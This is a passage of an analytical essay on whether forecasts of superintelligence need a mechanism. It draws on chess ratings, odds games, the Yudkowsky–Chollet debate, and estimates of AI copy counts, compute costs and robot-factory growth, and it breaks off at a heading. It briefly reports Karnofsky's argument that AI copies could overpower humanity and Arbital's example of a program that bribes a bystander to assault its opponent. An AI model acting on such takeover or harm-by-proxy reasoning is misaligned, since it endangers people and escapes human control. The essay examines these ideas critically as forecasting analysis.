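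Forecasts have the further difficulty that nobody has yet seen a superintelligence end a disease. As Machamer and colleagues remark, people know that aspirin can relieve a headache only because they know that it does relieve headaches. Molière's candidate had likewise heard of people who took opium and slept. A forecaster could define superintelligence to include the ability to end diseases, but would then have to show that someone can build such a system. If the definition covers only mental tasks, as it usually does, the forecaster has to show that doing them better is enough to end the disease.

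### A better battery at three levels of detail

Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence will design a better battery. The prediction could take any of these forms, with the chemistry much simplified:

1. The system designs a better battery because it is superintelligent.
2. The system proposes thousands of materials, simulates how each would behave, and has robots build test cells from the most promising. The robots charge and discharge the cells until they wear out, and the system uses the results to choose the next materials.
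3. The system replaces the graphite in one electrode with lithium metal, which stores more charge for its weight. Lithium tends to form needles as the cell recharges, and these can cause a short circuit, so the system adds a thin coating that makes the metal settle evenly.

The bare claim is compatible with a new battery next week or in thirty years, but the description of the research cycle allows a rough estimate of the time. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 charge-discharge cycles of two hours each. One test then takes twelve weeks, and five rounds take about fourteen months. Robots can test many cells at once, but each cell has to go through its cycles in order. If human researchers would spend another twelve weeks thinking before each round, a system that thought instantly would cut the total time in half. A defender might reply that a better mind would need only two rounds, or could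 predict how a cell will wear out from its first hundred cycles, and the two sides could then argue about those specific claims.

The research cycle also does fairly well by Cummins's standard, since mixing powders and measuring voltages are much simpler than inventing a battery. The weak point is the word "proposes". If picking good materials out of millions of possibilities takes all the ingenuity, the description has only moved the problem into that step, and "proposes" is as empty an explanation as "sleep-inducing power". The defender would then have to explain that step too, perhaps by describing how the system learns from the properties of known materials which new ones are worth trying.

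Once the chemistry is named, experts can check whether lithium passes through the coating, whether the coating cracks, and whether a factory could apply it cheaply. They may find that the coating fails, as Watson's holes did. But anyone who could supply the right chemistry would already have designed the battery, so demanding it of forecasters is unreasonable and would rule out every forecast of an invention. A forecaster can describe the research cycle without having made the discovery, so it is reasonable to ask for that.

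### Does Yudkowsky meet his own standard?

XiXiDu could use Yudkowsky's words against the idea of superintelligence because Yudkowsky had written so much about bad explanations. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), he cites Molière's joke and applies its lesson to vitalism, the theory that a special force, *élan vital*, makes living matter move. Someone who believed this would feel that they knew why their hand moves, but couldn't say in advance whether it would give off heat or absorb it. Yudkowsky lists four signs of such an answer:

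- It ends people's curiosity without telling them what to expect.
- It has no moving parts, only a substance or force.
- Its supporters are proud that ordinary science cannot explain the phenomenon.
- The phenomenon is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

Vitalism was not quite as empty as this suggests. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky himself calls the laboratory synthesis of urea, a substance found in urine, a major blow to the theory. The synthesis could count against vitalism only if the theory ruled something out.

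In November 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post on "recursion" and "magic", the last two items on a list of reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI ability. By recursion he means that a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. He tests the idea on cases where it fails. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself, but the faster compiler generally finds the same improvements as before, only sooner. He calculates that even on generous assumptions its total gain would go from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never pass 25%. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game without having played a human before, but then its self-improvement petered out.

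This part of the argument passes his test. It describes a process with interacting parts, and an explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off, which could turn out to be too few. In a follow-up, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he illustrates the idea with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend's income from the bond stays at $500 a year, but if he reinvested the money at the same rate, he would have about $5,700 a year after 50 years.

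Yudkowsky's explanation of why EURISKO stalled is less satisfactory. He says it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large space of possibilities. He does not say what this knowledge consists of or how a program might acquire it, so "insight" is little more than a name for whatever EURISKO was missing.

"Magic" is a weaker explanation. Yudkowsky uses the word for feats that a less capable mind could not have foreseen, such as nanotechnology, which the Victorians did not foresee although they foresaw flying machines. The possibility of such feats is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the limits of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also treats it as a reason to expect sudden jumps, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because the things nobody has foreseen may include obstacles as well as shortcuts. "Magic" also fails his own standard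 for an explanation, because it describes no mechanism. In *New report*, his outline of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later proposed studying the intelligence explosion by looking for its "underlying microfoundations" instead of drawing analogies with past events.

### Explaining and predicting

A poor explanation can still support a good prediction. Someone who knows only that opium causes sleep can't explain how it works, but can predict quite reliably what a large dose will do. In Cummins's example, a surveyor can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. Conversely, Watson's holes made protein synthesis easy to understand but led biologists to expect differences in RNA between species that they did not find.

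A defender of superintelligence could therefore admit that the word explains very little and still use it to make forecasts. Yudkowsky took this position in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a month before his post on magic. He asks there what he can expect of the chess champion Garry Kasparov when he cannot predict any of Kasparov's moves.

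## Whether success can be predicted without knowing the steps

Yudkowsky answers that he can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without predicting the moves. He compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore about how the game will end, and it can be wrong, because a vast number of final positions would count against it.

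*Belief in Intelligence* also gives the everyday example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive. The visitor doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but does have to believe that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city.

Whether the same grounds justify expecting a superintelligence to cure a disease depends on how similar a disease is to a chess opponent.

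### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players can put a number on Yudkowsky's expectation. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a rating based on past results. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800, the power is 0.01 and E is about 0.99. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve and gives 0.92 for a lead of 400. Neither method accounts for openings, styles or moves.

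In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) compared expected scores with the results of 1.54 million games. Players rated exactly 400 points above their opponents scored 88.2%, slightly less than expected. Those rated 700 to 900 points higher typically scored between 98% and 100%. Sonas found that the real difference in strength was about five-sixths of the difference in ratings, and the expected scores matched the results well once he corrected for this. He could find and measure the error because he had so many games.

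The prediction works because three conditions hold:

- **A measured record.** Both players have a history of results against opponents of known strength.
- **Fixed rules.** The next game has the same rules and starting position as the games behind the ratings.
- **A reachable goal.** Everyone knows that it is possible to checkmate a human opponent. Some games offer no such opportunity. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

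### Chess without a queen

The prediction that the stronger player will win depends heavily on the starting position. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, plays the chess program Stockfish, rated about 3549. The Elo formula gives him roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without a rook, he lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win. He concludes that some disadvantages are too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

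*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* tries to calculate how great a handicap would be too great for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and estimates that playing without a queen would reduce this to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should win reliably. But developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, for games in which it starts with missing pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by late 2025 a person had to be almost as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen.

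The tournament used slow games, most of them with Leela missing a rook. For decades, people had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer at this speed. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook games, drew 8 and lost 5, and everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. In the spring, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reported a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried to win the prize for a positive score over thirty fast games, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded.

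The effect of a missing rook depends heavily on how much time the players have. Without a rook, Leela performed at a level of about 2900 in games of a few minutes, but only about 2300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. So titotal is right that resources can outweigh skill, but how much skill is needed to make up for a given handicap surprised people who had studied chess all their lives, and they learned it by playing the games. Nobody has comparable results for a superintelligence that lacks money, laboratories or permission to run a trial.

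### Ageing is not an opponent

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a superintelligence will cure ageing. No person or machine has cured ageing, so the forecaster must rely on the system's record at other tasks. If it consistently designs better experiments than the best biologists, that is good evidence that it is a better biologist.

But a rating only compares players with each other. People lose at chess because they make mistakes, and old age is not an opponent that can make mistakes. If research were like chess, and the system were rated 800 points above the best human biologist, it should beat the biologist to a cure about 99 times in 100, provided that either of them finds one. The formula doesn't give the chance that both fail.

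Chess websites rate problems as well as players, by recording who solves each puzzle. A puzzle that defeats most players rated 2000 gets a rating above 2000. If nobody has ever solved a puzzle, its rating has no upper limit, because it may be slightly too hard for the best player so far or it may have no solution. Ageing is still unsolved, so its difficulty has no upper limit either.

There is some reason to think ageing has a solution. Hydras, tiny freshwater animals, show little or no sign of ageing, so no law of nature requires every animal to grow old. But whatever keeps a hydra young may not work in a body with a brain and a heart. This is weaker evidence than the visitor has on the way to the airport, who knows that the airport exists and that a road leads to it.

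Another difference is that a chess player knows every rule of the game, while people know only some of the fixed laws of biology. In a contest with people, incomplete knowledge of the rules might even help the more intelligent side. Arbital imagines a program that can't win at noughts and crosses by fair means, so it gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The chess argument therefore gives more support to the fear that a superintelligence would outwit people than to the hope that it would cure them, because curing a disease doesn't involve outwitting anyone.

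Failed attempts matter less in research than in chess, which favours the hope. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in MacTutor's *Norbert Wiener*, observed that one careless move can lose a chess game, whereas one good idea can make a mathematician's reputation, however many failed ideas came before it. A researcher with a 1% chance of success at each attempt has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. This is a good reason to expect a lot from a tireless machine in a field where a solution exists and is quick to check. In ageing research, however, checking a single attempt on people could take decades.

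### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. They disagree largely about whether a system can be good at solving problems in general. The chess argument depends on this being possible, because it extends a claim about one game to all of science.

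Chollet holds that intelligence is always specialised. He argues that a human brain is specialised for being human and would do badly in the body of an octopus. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with an old rule for predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This estimate starts at one half and reaches about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. With enough tosses it approaches the coin's true bias, whatever that is, and if the coin is fair, the rule's predictions are hardly any worse than those of someone who knew that from the start. A method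 can therefore be general in a useful sense without working in every imaginable universe.

Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have solved the great open problems and gained extraordinary power. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains are nearly the same, so the differences between people don't reveal the limits of intelligence. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't. He adds that no human could have single-handedly worked out the strategy of Go and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He asks why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific research.

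One answer is that Go meets all the conditions that make chess predictable. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules and could play any number of games against itself, each with a clear result. Erdil told Patel that people had tried to apply this kind of program to mathematics and other fields without much success. Other AI systems have since made great progress in mathematics, but a computer can check each proof in that field. No one can give an AI system a complete set of rules for how an organism works, so it can't practise in the same way.

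In *François Chollet*, a clip from the AI Podcast, Chollet accepts that any problem-solving process can go faster. His last defence is that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing. He also points out, correctly, that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it, but a defender of the explosion can't assume that the amount is small either. Yudkowsky says he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. He shows that Chollet has not proved an explosion impossible, but not how likely it is or how long it would take.

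### The air conditioner in 1517

One of Yudkowsky's examples in the reply is an air conditioner. It compresses a fluid to heat it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand, which cools the room. Someone in 1517 who saw the design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related.

Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment and mathematics, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. The air conditioner illustrates the strong form, in which the agent uses facts people don't know in strategies they would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. The ordinary form doesn't require superior intelligence, because even a rather stupid program can surprise people by searching options they seldom consider. Surprising behaviour alone is therefore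 poor evidence that a system is capable.

The example refutes the argument "I can't think of a way to do it, so there isn't one." It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular thing will happen. The physics behind the air conditioner also rules out a machine that runs for ever without fuel, which medieval and Renaissance engineers tried to build. Suppose a traveller from our time had told people in 1517 that the future would bring a box that cools a house and a wheel that never stops. They would have needed physics they didn't yet have to tell which of the two was possible.

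*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* goes further and predicts that most superhuman inventions will look familiar. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. The essay predicts that a superintelligence designing a fusion power plant would start from known ways of confining hot plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve them. But a reader objected in the comments that games with richer strategy hold more surprises. Noughts and crosses has none, chess has some and Go has more. On this pattern, a field as rich as biology should have more still, though a forecaster who relies on those surprises can't also claim to know when they will come.

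### Could this justify any prediction?

If forecasters never have to explain how a superintelligence would do something, they can apparently predict whatever they like. A forecaster could claim that it will cure ageing or control the weather, and add that its methods are beyond human understanding.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to argue that success can be predicted without knowing the steps. A person plays chess against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its moves estimates how likely it is to choose each legal option. The person then plays RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to those same estimates. The person's expectations about every single move are identical for the two machines, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. They would also think a strange move probably had an advantage they had missed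 if Deep Blue made it, but was probably just bad if RandomBlue did.

This also answers an objection that a reader raised in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads, even though the coin isn't intelligent. That prediction, however, follows from the chances for each toss. The person's estimates for each move are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so the prediction about Deep Blue must come from further knowledge of its goal and how good it is at achieving it.

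So the chess argument supports a prediction only if the forecaster names the goal, gives evidence of skill at reaching similar goals, and offers some reason to think this one can be reached. Someone who predicts weather control without doing any of this is using the argument's conclusion without its premises.

Even a forecaster who does all this may leave out the date, and then there is no set time to check the prediction, as there is when a chess game ends. In the comments on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), one reader wrote that a forecast several decades ahead without clear milestones is equivalent to a wild guess. The reader's example was a 1966 radio documentary that predicted weather control by 2000.

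Milestones would help. The company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease could have its system predict the results of other companies' drug trials before they finish. If the system got 35 out of 40 right while specialists got 22, the company would have started to build a measured record in the right field without explaining how the system made its predictions.

### Should a missing mechanism lower belief?

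Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents were once joined and had drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of the same freshwater reptile are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists rejected the idea, partly because Wegener could not adequately explain what could move a continent. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor convinced most geologists that new floor was forming and spreading. They accepted that the continents move while still arguing about exactly which forces were responsible.

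Homeopathy also lacks a mechanism, and chemists are right to count this against it. Many of its remedies go through thirty hundredfold dilutions, which probably leave no molecules of the original substance.

A missing mechanism is stronger evidence against a claim when the mechanism would probably have been found if the claim were true. Suppose a geologist in the 1920s gives continental drift a 50% chance before considering its cause. Nobody can see deep inside the Earth, so even if drift is real, there might be a 90% chance that its cause is still unknown. If drift is false, there is no cause to find. The missing mechanism should then lower the geologist's belief only to about 47%. Now suppose that if homeopathy worked, there would be only a 10% chance that chemists had failed to find out how in two centuries. Starting from 50%, the same calculation lowers belief in homeopathy to about 9%.

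Whether a missing mechanism counts against a forecast about superintelligence depends on which mechanism is missing. Even if a superintelligence is going to cure ageing, we shouldn't expect to know the treatment today, so not knowing it is weak evidence against the forecast. But people can already estimate how many experiments a cure might take and how long each would last. A forecaster who has never tried to do this has left out an estimate they could have made, and if that estimate comes to forty years, a forecast of ten is doubtful. Wegener himself got the speed wrong, believing that the continents were separating by metres a year, about a hundred times too fast. He also had fossils and coastlines as evidence that the continents had moved, whereas forecasters of superintelligence have no past cures to point to.

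Medicine has a more formal version of this debate. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that before medical researchers can establish that one thing causes another, they normally need evidence both that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present, which a clinical trial can provide, and that some mechanism connects the two. On a common reading of the Russo-Williamson thesis, researchers need good evidence that a mechanism exists but don't have to know all its details.

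Critics of the thesis often mention Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution in 1847. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. He had no germ theory to explain the drop, and many doctors were unconvinced, but they should surely have washed their hands anyway. A supporter of the thesis can agree, because people often have good reason to act before a causal claim is established. Similarly, someone can reasonably forecast a 20% chance of a cure for ageing on evidence that would never establish that one will be found.

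### When the mechanism is wrong

Evidence of a mechanism isn't enough by itself to predict success either. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that these would save lives. When researchers tested two of the drugs in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

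British planners made a similar mistake about air raids, as Richard Titmuss recounted in the official history of wartime social policy. By 1937 they expected a war with Germany to begin with sixty days of bombing, at around 600 tons a day. German raids on London in the First World War had caused roughly fifty casualties per ton, and the planners assumed that a third of casualties would be deaths. These figures give 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 dead.

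The planners' forecast specified the aircraft, the bombs, the order of events and a number for each stage, which is everything critics ask of a mechanism. But Germany did not bomb London heavily until a year into the war, after it had captured airfields in France. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire war, a tenth of the number the planners had expected in two months. They had taken their casualty rate from a few raids and assumed that Germany could and would attack with full force at once. Multiplying the number of AI researchers by their speed can produce an equally precise forecast, and it will be just as wrong if one of the figures is a bad guess.

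## The reply that speed, numbers and resources supply the mechanism

Some defenders accept the demand for a mechanism and think they can meet it. Large groups of skilled people already develop drugs and build industries, and how they do it is not mysterious. If an AI system could do what one skilled person does, many fast copies of it, with enough money and machines, could do what such a group does.

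Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has studied the economics of advanced AI for about twenty years, made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He assumed only that AI would have human abilities, train for far longer than a person can, run faster and copy itself. He did not assume that it would think in a much better way than people do.

### Speed

AI systems can already do the same mental work as a person in less time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared AI agents with human workers on the same tasks, and the agents took about 88% less time, which makes them roughly eight times as fast. At this rate, an office worker's year of 2,000 hours would take about ten days of continuous running. But people charged only about $25 per task on average, which suggests the tasks were small, so the speedup may not carry over to projects that last for months. The agents' work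 was also worse than the human workers'.

Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a proof has twelve such steps, each of which takes a month of thought. A thousand people would still need about a year, because they can't work on the steps in parallel. One mind eight times as fast would finish in a month and a half. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for outside events, such as the result of an experiment or a customer's decision.

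### Copies

A company that has trained one AI system can start another copy as soon as it has a free computer, while a hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait more than a decade for someone to train. The company also pays for training only once, however many copies it runs.

How much the extra copies achieve depends on how well the work divides. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which multiplying the number of researchers by N speeds up research by a factor of N^0.75. The speed-up is smaller than N because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic formula, for which they thank the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that researchers use up the easily divided tasks first, and gives a speed-up of 1 + 0.75 ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

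| Researchers multiplied by | Speed-up under N^0.75 | Speed-up under 1 + 0.75 ln N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 10 million | 178,000 | 13 |

The formulas give similar results for a few more researchers but vastly different results for millions more. No field has ever grown ten-million-fold, so there is little evidence to choose between them. Neither column accounts for discoveries tending to become harder as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under the less favorable formula, their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

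A profession that expands quickly may have to take less able people, whereas an AI system can be copied a million times with no loss of ability. But the copies have all learned from the same material and tend to make the same mistakes. A million of them could check each other's work and still miss an error that ten people with different training would catch.

### Money and machines

An AI system with money can rent a laboratory, hire staff and buy more chips. AI companies already spend heavily. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But these resources belong to the company, and its managers decide what the AI may do with them.

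Money also can't buy chips that nobody has made yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A developer that outbids its rivals can run more copies of its AI, but largely by leaving them with fewer chips. The total number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make chips or programmers find ways to run more copies on each one.

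### Karnofsky's several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of the copying advantage in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them was more intelligent than a capable person.

His argument starts from the difference between training a system, which means adjusting it on vast amounts of data until it works, and running the finished system. Training takes far more computing power. When it ends, the developer has a huge number of computers and an artificial worker that needs only a tiny share of them. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain:

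1. Training the first system that can do nearly any remote job takes 10^30 operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies for a year each.

That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and over 5% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research how to run more copies on each computer, so there might soon be billions of them.

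The number of copies is so large partly because the computer is so large. To perform 10^30 operations in a year, a developer would need about 32 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed. At $30,000 each, they would cost nearly a trillion dollars. If the system took only a thousandth as much training, the developer would need a thousandth as many chips and could run only 300,000 copies on them. Karnofsky also assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate would cut the number of copies to 30 million, but her central estimate for training is also higher than his, which would raise the number again.

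Karnofsky also posted *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader used another method to compare the computing power needed to train a model with the computing power needed to run it. The reader's rule of thumb is that the computing power used to train a language model can then produce about as much text as the model was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose the developer trains the model on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and a copy has to write ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year to do one person's job. Each copy would write 72 million tokens a year, so the computing power used in training would be enough for about 280,000 years of one person's work.

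This is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and closer to the workforce of a very large company than to a continent's. The reader still found his argument largely convincing, but expected the number of copies to level off as developers ran out of new text, while the quality of the copies' work kept improving.

Other readers wondered how so many copies would work together. One thought billions of them would need something like an AI government. Another thought copies with the same knowledge and the same way of deciding would amount to a single mind, which would make coordination easier but weaken the comparison with a population of different people.

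### What a copy costs in 2026

Running a capable system has become cheap. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) bases its cost estimates on the September list price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was $3.96 per million tokens written and $1.32 per million tokens read. At those prices, a year's output of 72 million tokens costs about $285. If the system reads twenty tokens for each one it writes, the reading adds about $1,900. The total is less than a twentieth of a $50,000 salary, although the system can't yet do everything a person on that salary does.

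Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold, a budget that initially pays for 280,000 workers would pay for 3.6 million a year later and more than 300 million within three years. If prices kept falling at this rate, Karnofsky could be wrong about the starting number by a factor of a thousand and still be right about the population a few years later.

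But these prices are for a fixed level of ability. The first system that can do nearly any remote job will probably be expensive, and it may have to reason at length about each task. Its developer could wait for the price to fall, but would then not have a large workforce from the first day.

### A chip that earns a wage

The growth forecast that Besiroglu gave Patel depends on how soon a chip that did human work would pay for itself:

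payback time = cost of the chip / yearly earnings

A $30,000 chip that does the work of someone who earns $50,000 a year pays for itself in about seven months. If that person earns $100,000, it takes less than four months. Besiroglu's round figure of a year leaves some room for other costs.

A chip also needs a building, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a very large AI data centre. On that basis, the total cost of a $30,000 chip is at least $50,000, and the payback time becomes six months to a year. Renting gives a similar answer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, prices an H100 at $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 for a year of continuous use.

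Shulman gets a much shorter payback time in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He assumes the chip does work worth $100 an hour and runs continuously, so it earns $30,000 in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

Besides taking the software for granted, both men assume that each chip can do the work of one person. Shulman explains this is a simplification, because an H100 has less memory than a brain. A very large model might have to be spread over 1,000 chips, which would then run it for thousands of tasks at once. The smallest possible purchase would then be a large team for $30 million, rather than a single worker for $30,000.

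The wage is a shakier assumption. The owners of the first chips to give legal advice compete with lawyers and can charge almost as much, but once there are a hundred million chips, their owners compete mainly with each other, which drives the price of advice down towards the cost of running the chips. Roytburg (2026), writing when token prices were falling, reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that investors already have a version of this worry. Low prices are good for customers, so society could still become much richer, but the owner of a new chip would wait longer to earn back its cost.

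A short payback time for the owner does not by itself show that the whole economy will grow quickly. The world's AI computing capacity already doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), but the world economy grows far more slowly. Shulman thinks this is because computers have been able to do only a small share of the economy's tasks. In the past, doubling computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. He expects a much larger effect once software can replace a person at nearly any job.

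### Machines that build machines

For the whole economy to double, machines have to produce more chips, and also the power stations, factories and tools that chip-making depends on. At present, a country that builds twice as many factories without finding more workers gets much less than twice the output. Shulman's robot-factory argument describes how this limit could disappear:

1. AI takes over the mental part of factory work, such as design, planning and supervision.
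2. People supply the hands. An AI system watches through a phone or headset and tells each worker what to do, so even a beginner can do skilled work.
3. Carmakers switch to making robots, much as American factories switched to military production in the Second World War. They make more than 60 million cars a year, and the same weight of machinery would be enough for about a billion human-sized robots.
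4. The robots replace the human hands and build more factories, chips and robots.

After the fourth step, growth depends on how long the machines take to build a copy of their whole collection. If that takes a year, the collection grows about a thousandfold in ten years, provided energy and raw materials last.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, tries to estimate this time. A robot that replaces a manual worker on $40,000 a year, works day and night and is twice as productive as average would earn about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory's cost is spread over many years of production. If everything has to double in one year, the first year's robots must cover almost the entire cost of the factory, which could raise that part of each robot's cost tenfold. Building the factory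 quickly also costs more. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then brings it back to about a year because AI would replace the human planners and managers whose salaries are part of today's costs.

As a check, it notes that American manufacturers in 2022 produced about half as much value as their physical capital was worth, which suggests a doubling time of about two years before any improvement from AI. Shulman is more optimistic and expects doubling times of months.

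The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. This is compatible with Forethought's estimate, though it sounds far more sceptical. If 100,000 robots doubled in number every year, there would be 100 million after ten years and a billion after a little more than thirteen. Shulman reaches a billion sooner mainly because he starts from the car industry rather than a few robots. He and the Asterisk speaker therefore disagree largely about how quickly car factories could switch to a product that nobody has yet made in large numbers.

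Erdil raises a different difficulty. Patel asked him about a city of robot factories in the desert that builds more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion in software alone, but pointed out that chipmakers depend on materials and equipment from all over the world. A city that must import an essential machine can grow only as fast as its suppliers can make that machine. He guessed that a self-sustaining set of industries could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city.

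### More labour or better thinking

Karnofsky and Shulman explain a large result by abilities that people are known to have, and they give figures that could turn out to be wrong. Their explanation is therefore not empty, unlike that of Molière's candidate, who explained sleep by a power to cause sleep. A critic might object that they explain the research of a million workers by the research of each one, much like explaining a noise by smaller noises in Cummins's example. That would be a good objection if they were trying to explain how research works, but they are forecasting how much of it will get done, and for that it may be enough to know what similar researchers have done before.

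But this defence changes the claim, because a million copies of a competent biologist are still only competent biologists. The group might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but its size only justifies predictions about what a very large number of competent biologists could do. Shulman in effect answers Kelly that AI will do the work. This is a good answer, but in giving it Shulman concedes Kelly's point that intelligence alone would not be enough.

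The company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease could reasonably expect 300,000 artificial biologists to get through decades of reading, analysis and planning in a few years. If human biologists were already on the way to a cure, the company should find it sooner. But a large workforce is no reason to expect a cure that depends on an idea no number of competent biologists would have.

Some people think the idea of superintelligence loses nothing when it is explained by speed, numbers and resources, because "super" always referred to the equipment. They argue that a machine with more speed, memory and copies does more of the thinking that people already do, just as a crane does the same lifting as a person but with heavier loads. They add that an expert can explain any real discovery to a patient learner, so no discovery requires a higher kind of mind to understand it.

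Critics may be right that there is no higher kind of mind, but understanding a discovery is much easier than making it. Many students can follow a proof that they would not have found in a lifetime. Better equipment can also help in ways that extra people can't. If a discovery depends on connecting two obscure facts, one mind that knows both may connect them at once, while a thousand people who each know only one may never share what they know.

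### A million von Neumanns

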